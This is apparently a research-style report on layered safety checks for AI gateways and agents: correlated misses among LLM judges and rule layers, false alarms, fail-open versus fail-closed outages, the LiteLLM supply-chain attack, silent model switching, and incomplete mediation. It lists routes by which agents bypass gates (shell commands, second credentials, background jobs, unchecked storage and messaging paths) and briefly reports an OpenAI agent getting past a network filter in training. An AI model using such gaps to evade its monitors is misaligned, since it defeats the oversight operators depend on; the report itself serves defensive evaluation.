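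After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the coding agent goes back to asking the user. This leaves the most troublesome sessions to the user, who is the weaker check according to Anthropic's own figures.

### Do the errors multiply?

In Anthropic's two-stage judge, the second stage can only release what the first has stopped. In many other layers, each check can stop an action, so a harmful action gets through only if every check misses it. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, the pair misses 1% only if their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely.

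Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safety layers on 1,119 agent actions, such as shell commands and database changes. Of these, 560 were labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions to warn about. The study tested one rule layer, made of 174 text patterns, and four LLM judges (GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic).

Two of the pairs show the range of results:

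| | Rule layer and a judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates alone | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Joint miss rate observed | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Both pairs include the judge Claude Opus, which missed 59 of the 560 actions on its own. The rule layer was less accurate than the other judge, Claude Haiku, when each was tested alone, but it caught 52 of the 59 actions Opus missed, while Haiku caught 30.

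Yang turns such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", written n_mult. If k independent layers each miss a share g of harmful actions, together they miss g multiplied by itself k times. Working backwards from an observed joint miss rate P gives

n_mult = ln(P) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of their product.

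For the rule layer and the judge, g is the square root of 0.134 × 0.105, or about 0.119. The joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125. Dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate (−4.38) by the logarithm of g (−2.13) gives 2.06. The pair therefore performs like two independent layers, and chance could easily explain the small excess over 2.

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052. The natural log of the joint miss rate divided by the natural log of g is −2.96/−2.25, or 1.32. The second judge therefore adds about a third of a layer, though it costs as much to run as a full one.

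A score of 1 means complete overlap only when the layers have equal miss rates. If the rates differ, the minimum score is higher, because the joint miss rate can't exceed that of the better layer. With miss rates of 50% and 10%, for example, complete overlap gives 1.54. A score of 1.6 for that pair would look good but be barely above the minimum, so Yang reports the minimum beside every result.

The other pairs showed the same pattern. An action counted as missed unless a layer stopped it. By that measure, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rule layer combined with any one judge was equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 layers, fewer than the rule layer combined with any single judge.

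Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on most of the actions, and pairing it with each of the other four was equivalent to having between 1.26 and 1.34 layers. Judges from separate vendors already share a good part of their gaps, so a market of competing products is less diverse than it appears. This matters for the worry that a common safety layer would spread one gap to everybody.

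### Why judges miss the same actions

Two judges can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some actions are harder to judge than others. Suppose a tenth of harmful actions are hard, and any judge misses 70% of them. The rest are easy, and any judge misses 4%. Each judge then misses 10.6% overall. Even if the judges err independently on each action, they jointly miss 49% of the hard ones and 0.16% of the easy ones, or 5.0% of the total, which is close to what Yang observed. Eckhardt and Lee made this point about software in 1985, showing that differences in difficulty can make independently written programs fail on the same inputs.

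Yang tried to measure how much of the overlap in misses comes from difficulty, rating each action by how many of the other layers missed it. The estimated share ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which layers did the rating and what counted as a miss. The rest could come from a shared flaw or from difficulty that the rating didn't capture. In Karne's experiments, 15 of the 21 possible pairs among seven monitors missed requests together more often than independent errors would explain. The monitors and the model they protect also responded to the same features of a request's wording, which points to at least one shared cause.

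In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven combined safeguards and found no pair whose failures were measurably more correlated than those from two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. The failures did overlap, but much of the overlap came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others, so the results don't show that particular combinations of safeguards caused it.

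Accuracy matters, but a layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it will add. Yang took every trio of the four judges, counted the harmful actions each trio missed, and totaled how many of those misses a new layer would catch. The rule layer caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no more of the trios' misses, because the judges were already stopping everything it found. A crude list of 50 patterns, which alone missed 86% of harmful actions, still caught nine of the trios' misses.

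A company choosing checks from a leaderboard can easily go wrong here. The top two guards may be the two most alike.

### Extra checks bring extra false alarms

When any check can stop a message, false alarms add up. Claude Opus wrongly flagged 16 of Yang's 379 harmless actions, and Claude Haiku wrongly flagged 18. Together they would stop between 18 and 34 harmless actions, depending on how many both flagged.

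A fair test of a second check compares the pair with the first check alone at the same total number of false alarms. Otherwise, the pair may look better only because it flags more of everything, which the operator could also achieve by lowering the first check's threshold.

Karne's results look very different under that test. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in one wording and answered in another, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 153, and the best pair of monitors let through 108. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. When Karne allowed gpt-oss-safeguard alone to flag the same 1.8%, it let through 116, eight more than the pair.

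With the total held to 1%, no pair of monitors beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone when either one could raise the alarm. When the two monitors' scores were averaged, one pair out of 21 beat it. All seven monitors together did worse than the best one alone, letting 184 requests through, because each had to be stricter about raising an alarm to keep the total down. None of Karne's seven monitors was a rule layer, so these results don't contradict Yang's finding that rules and judges complement each other.

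### How far Yang's result carries

Yang's study tested the checks on actions fixed in advance, with nobody trying to beat them. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them and then try to fool the judge. A pair of checks that provides two layers of protection against ordinary mistakes may provide much less against an attacker, and Yang warns against reading the result as evidence of protection from a targeted attack.

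The tests also favored the rule layer, because it comes from Yang's own project, AgentTrust, as do all three sets of actions. The team tuned the rules on one set of 300 actions. It later wrote another set of 630, and whenever a case exposed a missing rule, it added the rule and kept the case. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of these two sets.

On the remaining set, which covers cloud services and other areas its rules were not written for, the rule layer missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. If its errors were entirely independent of those of a judge that misses 10.5%, the two together would miss about 5.6%, which is no better than the two judges managed. To get the benefit of a rule layer, somebody has to keep writing rules for the work that the agents actually do.

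Yang also ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. The rule layer failed to stop 77% of them, and the judges failed to stop between 60% and 73%. These rates are high partly because Yang assumed that every snippet deserved a block and counted a warning as a miss. When the rule layer was paired with a judge, their misses fell about halfway between complete overlap and independence, so the combined miss rate was no longer close to the product of the individual rates. Their misses still overlapped less than those of two judges.

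Even on Yang's own data, the evidence for independence is weaker than a score of 2.06 suggests. The difference between the two kinds of pair is clear when all the actions are pooled, but within each set the margins of error overlap. Yang also formally tested whether the rule layer and the judges are independent, using criteria fixed in advance. No pair passed in a way that could establish independence, so we can conclude only that the study detected no link between the rule layer's errors and the judges' errors.

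The individual miss rates are less stable than the difference between rule pairs and judge pairs. Yang collected verdicts from the same recorded version of Claude Sonnet on two occasions, with different instructions and batch sizes. It raised 6 false alarms on the 379 harmless actions the first time and 76 the second. The difference between rule pairs and judge pairs persisted through such changes, even when the vendor switched one judge to another model version partway through a collection. A company that assumes its own installation of a judge will match a published error rate could be off by a factor of ten.

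Finally, some results depend on what counts as a miss. A layer in Yang's study could allow an action, block it, or send it to a human for review. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to review. If review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of them and was easily the most accurate judge. If review counts as a miss, its miss rate was 9.8%, only slightly better than Claude Opus's 10.9%. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice, each time to the advantage of the judge that sent the most actions to review.

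The right choice depends on the people who receive the escalations, and Yang had no data on them. Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, provide a rough guide. If reviewers stopped the same share of the 47 escalated actions, about 41 would go ahead, and GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be 8.7%. Reviewers who see only a few escalations a day, each with an explanation, would surely do better than people clicking through a coding session. But they would have to stop nearly all the escalated actions to bring the rate close to 1.4%.

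## What happens when the layer itself fails, and can it be managed?

A layer that never gave a wrong verdict could still go down, or an attacker could take it over. Its behavior could also change without warning, because many layers rely on a model that another company hosts and updates.

### How much downtime does a layer add?

A request succeeds only if the application, the gateway and the model are all working. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are up 99.7% of the time (0.999³). That means about 2.2 hours of outage in a 30-day month, compared with 0.7 for a single service. A guard model hosted as a fourth service would raise this to 2.9 hours if the gateway refuses requests whenever the guard is down. If the gateway lets them through, the outage stays at 2.2 hours, but nothing checks the traffic for 0.7 hours a month.

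A very reliable gateway hardly matters in this sum. At the 99.999% that PayPal reports, it would add about 26 seconds a month.

Operators can also run a spare gateway. If two gateways are each up 99.9% of the time and either can take all the traffic, both are down at once for one millionth of the time, or under three seconds a month, again assuming they fail independently. But spares tend to share software, settings and a data centre. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a newsletter article, reports that a main system and its backup went down together when the Amazon cloud region hosting both failed in October 2025. Switching from one Claude model to another carries the same risk, since a single incident at Anthropic in October 2026 affected five models.

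Switching vendors reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within about half an hour. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* relays separate explanations for two of them, a routing error at OpenAI and a failure at the Memphis computing centre that runs Grok. Nobody publicly explained the timing, which may have been chance. A gateway that relied on those three vendors to back each other up had little to fall back on that morning.

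Gateways have outages of their own. The gateway vendor Portkey announced a major outage on 26 November 2026 without giving a cause, according to outages.live's *Portkey* (2026). outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) lists errors on the same day in Cloudflare's AI gateway for Google's Gemini 4 models.

### How one failed check stopped the traffic

The clearest account of a check bringing down live traffic comes from outside AI gateways, at Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for about a fifth of all websites. Cloudflare scores requests by how likely they are to come from a bot, using a model that reads a file of traits. It refreshes this file every few minutes to keep up with attackers. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The software had reserved memory for 200 traits, far more than the 60 or so in use,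 and it crashed when the new file exceeded that limit. Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025) lists ChatGPT and Claude among the affected services. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025), observing from outside Cloudflare, also traced the errors to the point where the bot check tried to evaluate requests.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, and the bad file affected the two versions differently. The new version returned errors, so in effect it failed closed. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away real visitors, while customers who didn't use it were unaffected. Cloudflare hadn't planned either outcome. A guard model could fail similarly if it scores requests from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful and returns 0 when it crashes. The layer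 would then fail open, and the log would show the requests as safe.

Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Engineers took more than two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each refresh could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack. Once they had identified the file, replacing it took most of another hour.

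Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the outage lasted two hours and ten minutes and that the company's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare check that was down. An AI gateway needs an off switch that doesn't run through the gateway. For example, a team that repairs its systems with a coding agent can't use it to fix the gateway if the agent can reach its model only through that gateway.

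### Should a broken check let traffic through?

Suppose the check is down. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, H the damage from letting one through, and B the cost of refusing a harmless one. Failing open costs pH per request on average and failing closed costs (1 − p)B, so failing closed is better when

H/B > (1 − p)/p.

If 100 requests per million are harmful, blocking all requests during an outage (failing closed) is better than letting them all through unchecked (failing open) only if letting a harmful request through is more than about 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The model will refuse some harmful requests by itself, which lowers the average harm of letting one past the layer and favours failing open. But the share of harmful requests may rise during an outage if people who want to make them find out that the check is off. If it rises to one in a hundred,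 the required ratio drops to 99.

Failing open is usually reasonable for a chatbot whose filter mainly stops rude or off-topic answers. It would be reckless for a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, because H is enormous. Until the main check is back, the operator of such a model should refuse all requests, or at least use a simple rule layer to refuse any related to biology.

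In a hospital, blocking output when a safety layer fails can hurt people too. Suppose an assistant warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and a filter checks each warning before it appears. If the filter fails and blocks every warning, a doctor may prescribe one of those combinations. It would be better to show the warnings marked as unchecked. The same hospital may send notes to an outside model for summarising, after a layer has removed the patients' names. If that layer fails, the notes should stay in the hospital, because staff can write the summaries by hand but can't take the data back once it has been sent.

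When the safety layer fails, an agent with payment rights should normally stop, because a payment sent an hour late rarely does much harm, while one sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. Refusing a call can still do damage if the agent is halfway through a job, for example if it has cancelled an old order but not yet placed the new one. The gateway should therefore hold the call and check it later instead of refusing it, and somebody needs the authority to release wages due that day.

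Cloudflare has since reviewed how each of its critical products fails. When an update is unreadable, Cloudflare now keeps the last working configuration, which it calls failing stale. If no old configuration is available, the bot check fails open, while other products fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Failing stale also makes sense for AI safety layers, since yesterday's rules miss only what has changed overnight, but it doesn't help if the check itself has crashed.

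### What did the attack on LiteLLM expose?

Developers install LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two poisoned versions there. These versions searched the machines they were installed on for passwords and access keys and sent what they found to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the targets as cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and environment variables, the settings where programs often store their keys to AI models.

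LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the download count better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and 119,000 in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, even though many users had locked their systems to an older, unaffected version. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. From this, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs take whatever version is newest. One company's build system can download a package many times, so far fewer than 119,000 companies would have been exposed.

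The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official packaged gateway, which fixes the version of everything it installs. Some of the people at risk had never chosen LiteLLM, but had installed an agent framework or an MCP server that used it.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, trace the attack to a security scanner in its build system. Attackers had already compromised the scanner, which ran in the same environment as the company's long-lived publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff replaced the keys, brought in Google's Mandiant to investigate and advertised for a security engineer. They also paused releases, and a clean new version came out about six days after the attack.

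It happened again in October, according to techtrenches.dev, and the malicious code reportedly also copied the database tables in which a gateway stores its keys to model providers. LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March, but the article says it loosened a release check that week to ship more often. The article blames that change and credentials that should have been cancelled months earlier.

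*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that the March attackers needed to compromise only one package to reach all these keys. If a company has twenty applications and no gateway, each application may hold one vendor's key, and a thief who breaks into one application gets only that key. Moving the keys into a gateway protects the applications, but a thief who breaks into the gateway gets every key. Whoever has the keys can run models at the company's expense.

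The logs may be even more valuable, since they can contain contracts, source code and medical details that staff pasted into prompts. Someone who controls the gateway could also switch off its checks or alter the answers. Operators can reduce the damage by giving each key a spending limit and an early expiry date, and by storing the logs elsewhere under separate credentials.

### Changing a rule without breaking the service

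Safety teams want to change rules quickly, and quick changes caused both of Cloudflare's outages that winter. The second, on 5 December 2025, followed a hurried update meant to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw. It cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own staff and then to growing shares of customers. It reversed a release automatically if something went wrong. But configuration changes skipped those stages and reached the whole network within seconds. Most configuration changes now go through the stages.

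Suppose a gateway handles a million requests a day, and a new rule that should block 0.1% of harmless requests blocks 5% because of a typo. If the operator tries the rule on 1% of traffic first, it checks about 420 requests an hour and blocks around 21 instead of the expected one at most, so the mistake is obvious within the hour. If the operator had applied the rule to all traffic, it would have blocked about 2,100 requests in that time.

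A typo that stops the rule from matching anything is harder to notice, because it causes no errors or user complaints. An automatic rollback triggered by error rates would leave the rule in place. To catch the mistake, the operator has to regularly send known harmful examples through the live layer and check that it still stops them.

Cloudflare spent more than two quarters on its repairs, which included new release software and emergency access routes for 18 key services. In April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 staff. Few of the hospitals and laboratories that might run a safety layer could attempt anything similar, so to manage failures they would probably have to rent a layer from a provider that can.

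### Can a layer change when its operator hasn't touched it?

An operator that uses another company's model as a judge can get different verdicts without changing its own settings. While collecting verdicts on agent actions, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 12 of those cases the switch followed a refusal, and in two more the transcript showed a sequence of versions. In the other 36, the only trace was a field in each response that names the model, so an operator that didn't save this field could not have detected the switch.

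The rate of switching also varied between sets. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the set on cloud services and similar areas, but only 32% of those in the set that the team had used to tune its rules. Yang draws no conclusion about why. A company that tests its layer on one kind of action and deploys it on another could end up relying on a model it had hardly tested.

Moving to a newer version of a model can more than double the number of harmful actions missed. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 harmful actions, if referrals to a human count as catches. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one collection and 38 in another.

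Requesting an exact model version helps the operator get the intended model. When Yang requested exact versions of three Claude models, the requested model answered every call. But when Yang used a general name, "deepseek-chat", all 1,638 answers came from a model called deepseek-v4-flash. Even an exact version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Opus 4.8 missed 48 harmful actions in one collection and 72 in another that presented the tasks differently. Vendors also retire old models, so the operator will eventually have to change versions.

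The practical defence is to record which model gave each verdict and to rerun a fixed set of test cases every day or so. On 100 harmful cases, a switch like the one between the two Sonnets would show up as about 17 misses instead of 4 to 7. A rise from 10 misses to 12 would be only weak evidence of a change. Yang found that judging cases one at a time instead of in batches alone changed about one verdict in ten.

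### Alerts, appeals and logs

In the earlier example, a layer that checked a million requests produced 10,089 flags, of which 90 were correct. If that is one day's traffic and each flag takes two minutes to review, the work takes 336 hours and requires 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The second automatic check in that example clears 95% of the false alarms, but also nine of the correct flags. That leaves about 580 flags, which two or three people could review in a day. Most of what they read would still be harmless, and Anthropic's testers became worse at spotting dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Someone also has to be available at night, and keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs.

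An alert is useful only if someone acts on it quickly. In the LiteLLM attack, the first user report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took another 72 minutes to quarantine the package. When attackers poisoned another package, telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine automatically, but the quarantine still came 117 minutes after the first report. An outside programme funds the posts of the two security specialists who worked with LiteLLM's team.

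A user whose harmless request is refused needs to be able to appeal, but may not know where. PayPal's requests to Claude can pass through layers run by three companies, and a PayPal employee may see only that the request failed. Error messages can also mislead. According to techtrenches.dev, a faulty limiter at OpenAI refused requests to its coding tool for about 50 minutes in June 2026, returning the standard code for "too many requests". A program that relied on that code would have kept waiting. Refusals should at least identify the layer responsible and include a reference number, which can be done without revealing the rule. The operator can then test its next version on the false alarms confirmed by successful appeals.

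A reviewer needs the text of the request to decide an appeal, and storing it creates legal duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The EU's AI Act will require companies that deploy high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

These duties are easier to reconcile if the log holds usage data, as PayPal's does, instead of whole conversations. An operator could keep the usage data for the full period and the encrypted text of refused requests for only the few weeks when users can still appeal. But the operator would have no text from harmful requests that got through, so it would learn little about them.

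### One central layer or several small ones?

In a hypothetical example, ten departments can share one gateway or run one each. Every gateway is up 99.9% of the time and has a 2% chance of a break-in per year, and the gateways fail independently.

| | One shared gateway | Ten separate gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Average outage for each department, per month | 0.7 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Time when at least one department is cut off, per month | 0.7 hours | 7.2 hours |
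| Time when all ten are cut off, per month | 0.7 hours | almost none |
| Chance that thieves get some keys, per year | 2% | 18% |
| Chance that thieves get all the keys, per year | 2% | almost none |

Each department does equally well on average whether it shares a gateway or has its own. A shared gateway has fewer incidents, but each one affects the whole organisation. Separate gateways therefore suit an organisation that could cope with losing any one department's service but not all ten at once.

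In practice the small gateways would probably be worse. A team that runs one gateway can have people on call and practise for emergencies, while ten part-time administrators mostly can't. If the small gateways are up only 99.5% of the time, each department loses 3.6 hours a month. Security fixes may also take longer to reach all ten.

Cloudflare runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and sends updates to free customers first. It expects that a bad update to its system for running customers' programs would affect only a small percentage of free customers before being automatically reversed. Separate copies don't protect against a flaw they all share, such as a missing rule for a kind of harmful request.

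Updating at different times can also limit the damage when everyone uses the same product. The poisoned LiteLLM versions were available for about two and a half hours by PyPI's count, so a company that waited three days before installing anything new would not have received them. PyPI recommends such delays, with an exception for urgent security fixes. But a delay works only if somebody examines new versions in the meantime. In March, PyPI learned of the problem from 13 user reports. If every user had been waiting, the researchers who scan new packages would have had to find it.

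## Which uses of AI never pass through such a layer?

The error rates in the earlier sections count only requests and actions that reached a check. Let c be the share of harmful actions that reach the layer, and m the layer's miss rate. If nothing else stops harmful actions, the share that succeeds is 1 − c(1 − m). With c at 90% and m at 3.4%, about 13% succeed. Halving the miss rate lowers this to 11.5%, but halving the share that bypasses the layer lowers it to 8.2%.

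Operators will find c much harder to measure than m, because the layer doesn't log actions that bypass it. Attackers also look for unmonitored routes, so c is probably lower for harmful actions than for actions in general.

### Models that people run themselves

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Someone who runs one on a laptop needs no account, and no company receives the prompts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to control AI at the point of use, such as output filters, identity checks and rate limits. Cloud platforms have ten of these as primary levers, more than any other kind of authority in the analysis, including national regulators. All ten stop working when the model never contacts a platform, which in Ansari's view leaves only control over the chips.

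Networks such as Petals and Bittensor fall between running a model on a laptop and using a commercial service. They split the work of answering one request across machines that belong to different people, sometimes in different countries. Each operator handles only part of that work, so nobody in the network is well placed to check all of it.

A company that hosts an open model on its own servers can still put a gateway in front of it. But unless a law says otherwise, the company alone decides whether to use one, and it can switch the gateway off without telling anyone.

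On mid-2026 benchmarks, open-weight models were roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill. A filter found only on closed models may therefore delay public access to a dangerous ability by a year or less. The delay is longer for people with only a laptop, since the strongest open models need servers. For everyday work such as summarising documents, a model a year behind is usually good enough, so the gap does little to keep people on hosted services.

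It is hard to measure how much AI use is local, because running a model on a laptop creates no billing record. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one copy may serve a whole company for a year while another sits unused. Ansari argues that platform controls miss a growing share of use, but infers this from the improving abilities of open models, not from usage data. The inference is plausible, but hosted services are improving too, which could draw use away from local models.

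### Staff on private accounts

Suppose an employee pastes a client's contract into a personal chatbot account. The request skips the employer's layer, which would have masked the client's name, but still passes through whatever layer the vendor runs, which might stop a question about weapons. Because a request can be covered against one harm but not another, a coverage figure is of little use unless readers know whose layer was counted.

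Suppose the employer's model providers bill it for 100,000 calls in a month, and its gateway logged 95,000 of them. Coverage appears to be 95%. If staff also made 25,000 calls from private accounts, which don't appear on those bills, the true figure is 76%. To find those calls, the employer would have to search its network logs for connections to AI services or ask its staff. Network logs miss calls made from a phone on mobile data, and people tend to under-report things their employer has forbidden, so any estimate of unapproved use should have a wide margin of error.

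False alarms probably make this worse. When the gateway refuses an employee's harmless request, the employee can immediately ask the same question through a private account.

### Mandatory mediation

Operators of agents want mandatory mediation, which means that every action must pass the check before it takes effect. The older name in computer security is complete mediation, which *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act without passing the check. "The agent" here includes the model, the code that drives it and every process that either starts. If a coding agent can't send mail through the gateway but can write and run a script that sends mail, mediation is incomplete.

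Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, built a layer for companies where several agents share the same data. For example, an accounting agent might read payroll figures, a finance agent might put them into a budget report, and a sales agent might email the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary on its own. OpenAgentFlow places hooks in the software that carries out the agents' actions, including screen taps, tool calls and requests to other programs. Each hook records, in a common format, who is about to act, on what and with what content. A shared enforcement point then allows, blocks or rewrites the action, or escalates it for review. It also stores sensitive values captured by the hooks, so it can recognise the payroll figures in the email even if the sales agent has no record of where they came from.

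Chen and colleagues limit their guarantee to instrumented actions, those that go through software with a hook in it, because the enforcement point never receives any others. Uninstrumented actions can also weaken the checks on instrumented ones. If the accounting agent read the payroll file through a program without a hook, the layer would have no record that the figures were payroll data. It might then allow an email containing them, even though it checked the email.

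In tests, the layer performed well on actions that reached the enforcement point. On 1,220 recorded agent steps from a public benchmark, it caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened on 2.0% of safe ones. It sent 41% of the actions to a language model for a final decision. When the same model judged every action directly, it caught slightly more unsafe actions (98.6%) but stopped 11.4% of the safe ones. However, the benchmark sends every pending action to the layer, so it doesn't measure how often actions would bypass the layer.

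In a live test, which is closer to real use, Chen and colleagues ran 100 tasks on an emulated Android phone, and the layer blocked 82.5% of the attacks. Two runs left no usable record, and the team excluded them from the scores. The cause may have been a simple logging fault, but we can't tell from the scores whether anything got past the layer in those runs.

### Finding the unwatched routes

An operator who wants complete mediation has to list every route an agent could take. *ZeroGate* (2026) names several that a gate must cover:

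- repeat attempts after a failure
- a second set of credentials
- direct calls to a vendor's programming library
- commands in a shell
- jobs that run in the background

Running a layer in shadow mode, where it logs activity without blocking it, helps an operator find routes the layer doesn't cover. This logging prevents nothing, so *ZeroGate* recommends that operators exclude those routes from any claim about enforcement.

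Failing closed doesn't help here either. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) points out that a rule to refuse by default applies only to operations that reach the enforcement point. It recommends auditing every path by which an agent could change something outside its permitted area.

*Governed MCP* reports a count of this kind for an operating system with a tool gateway built into its core. It found 59 paths from agents to the system, of which 43 went through a check, and it withdraws an earlier version's claim of 123 paths, all of them checked. Ten of the other 16 paths only read information or did pure computation, and the paper judges that they need no check. The remaining six let an agent store and fetch data or send and receive messages unchecked. The paper plans to address these six in a later release.

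By this count, the gateway covers 43 of the 49 paths that matter, or 88%. The share of actions it covers could be higher or lower, since an agent might use the six uncovered paths constantly or never. Few operators publish such a list, and this author found the gaps only by rebuilding the test. A company that has never made a list should probably assume that it has gaps too.

Isolation can also fail after an operator sets it up. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that one of its agents had got past a network filter during training.

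A common standard would not close these gaps by itself. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes rules for approving high-risk actions, distinguishes what a specification can require from what is true of a particular installation. A specification can require a valid permit at every conforming check, but it can't ensure that every path to a company's bank account has a check on it. Two companies could install the same conforming product, and one might leave open an administrator's page that lets an agent make payments without passing the check. Under the proposal, each company would therefore state which effects it protects and which other routes it has closed. Buyers who compare products only by whether they conform would miss differences between installations.

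### Who can get around an output filter?

People differ in how easily they can avoid a layer. Ansari rated the twenty mechanisms against adversaries in four roles: the developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who retrains the model. Each role has three levels of capability, which gives twelve cases. The ratings for output filtering are:

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
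|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| Deployer | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| User | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Person who retrains the model | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |

Output filtering is adequate in two cases, partial in five and inadequate in five. It works best against users, because users of a hosted service must send their requests through the filter, while a capable deployer can host the model and leave the filter out.

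The other mechanisms show a similar pattern. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against the most capable users. Those three are two kinds of usage accounting and a method of signing tool calls. None of them stops a harmful answer, though they may help an investigator afterwards.

No mechanism is fully adequate against a state-level deployer, and only three are partly adequate: proof from secure hardware of which model is running, signed tool calls, and rate limits. The other seventeen are inadequate. The case for rate limits depends on the assumption that even a deployer with its own servers must use a commercial platform to reach a large scale, which seems doubtful for a state that can build its own data centres.

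These ratings are one person's judgment. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53, or 0.74 when weighted to give partial credit for near misses. With only seven items, changing one rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. More importantly, the second rater judged only how ready each mechanism was for use. Nobody independently checked the ratings of how well the mechanisms hold up against adversaries, including the ratings in the table.

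A different rater could easily get different counts. The ranking of deployers and users is less likely to change, because it follows from who controls the machine, and whoever controls it can delete the filter instead of having to fool it.

### What survives when someone retrains the model?

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining a model can remove its tendency to refuse requests, even when the person doing the training doesn't intend it. Whether a safety control stays in place depends on where it runs.

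Anyone who can change a model's parameters can remove the refusals that safety training added. Permission checks and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) usually run in the software around the model, so they stay in place unless the same person also controls that software. Retraining the model also doesn't stop a platform that belongs to someone else from running a separate guard model, limiting the rate of requests or suspending accounts.

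Suppose a customer retrains a model through a cloud service until it stops refusing. The service's guard model still checks the answers, and the service can close the account. If the customer downloads an open model and retrains it at home, no service can do either.

Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against a moderately capable person who retrains the model. That is too harsh for the first of these situations, because Ansari rates the mechanism as a whole and gives no credit for parts that run outside the model. Ansari acknowledges that a reader who gave that credit would rate some of these cases higher.

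The platform may run probes, but they depend on the model's internal signals, which retraining changes. A platform that lets customers retrain models would probably need to retest its probes on each new version. A guard model that reads only the text could stay as it is.

A platform could also check which model is running. Secure hardware can produce a signed statement that identifies the model, so a retrained copy could not pass as the original. Ansari found that this hardware exists, but that none of the four large vendors in the study offered such statements through the interface customers use to call models. The statements would also help only where someone requests them, and nobody does when a model runs on a user's own laptop.

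## How much do today's layers differ from one another?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer to filter their models' output, but a customer who switches between them has to learn a different product each time. Ansari compared the four using documentation from May 2026, examining Amazon in less depth than the others. The table combines that comparison with details from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, an OpenAI moderation guide and, for Amazon, the Agent Security Index, an online directory of security products.

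| | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Paid service, also usable with other companies' models | Classifiers on Anthropic's own servers | Free classifier that the customer calls | Filters built into the Gemini service |
| What it looks for | Harmful content, banned words and topics, personal data, prompt attacks, unsupported claims | Cyberattacks, biological harm, help with rival AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, other harms | 13 categories, three of them for self-harm | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content |
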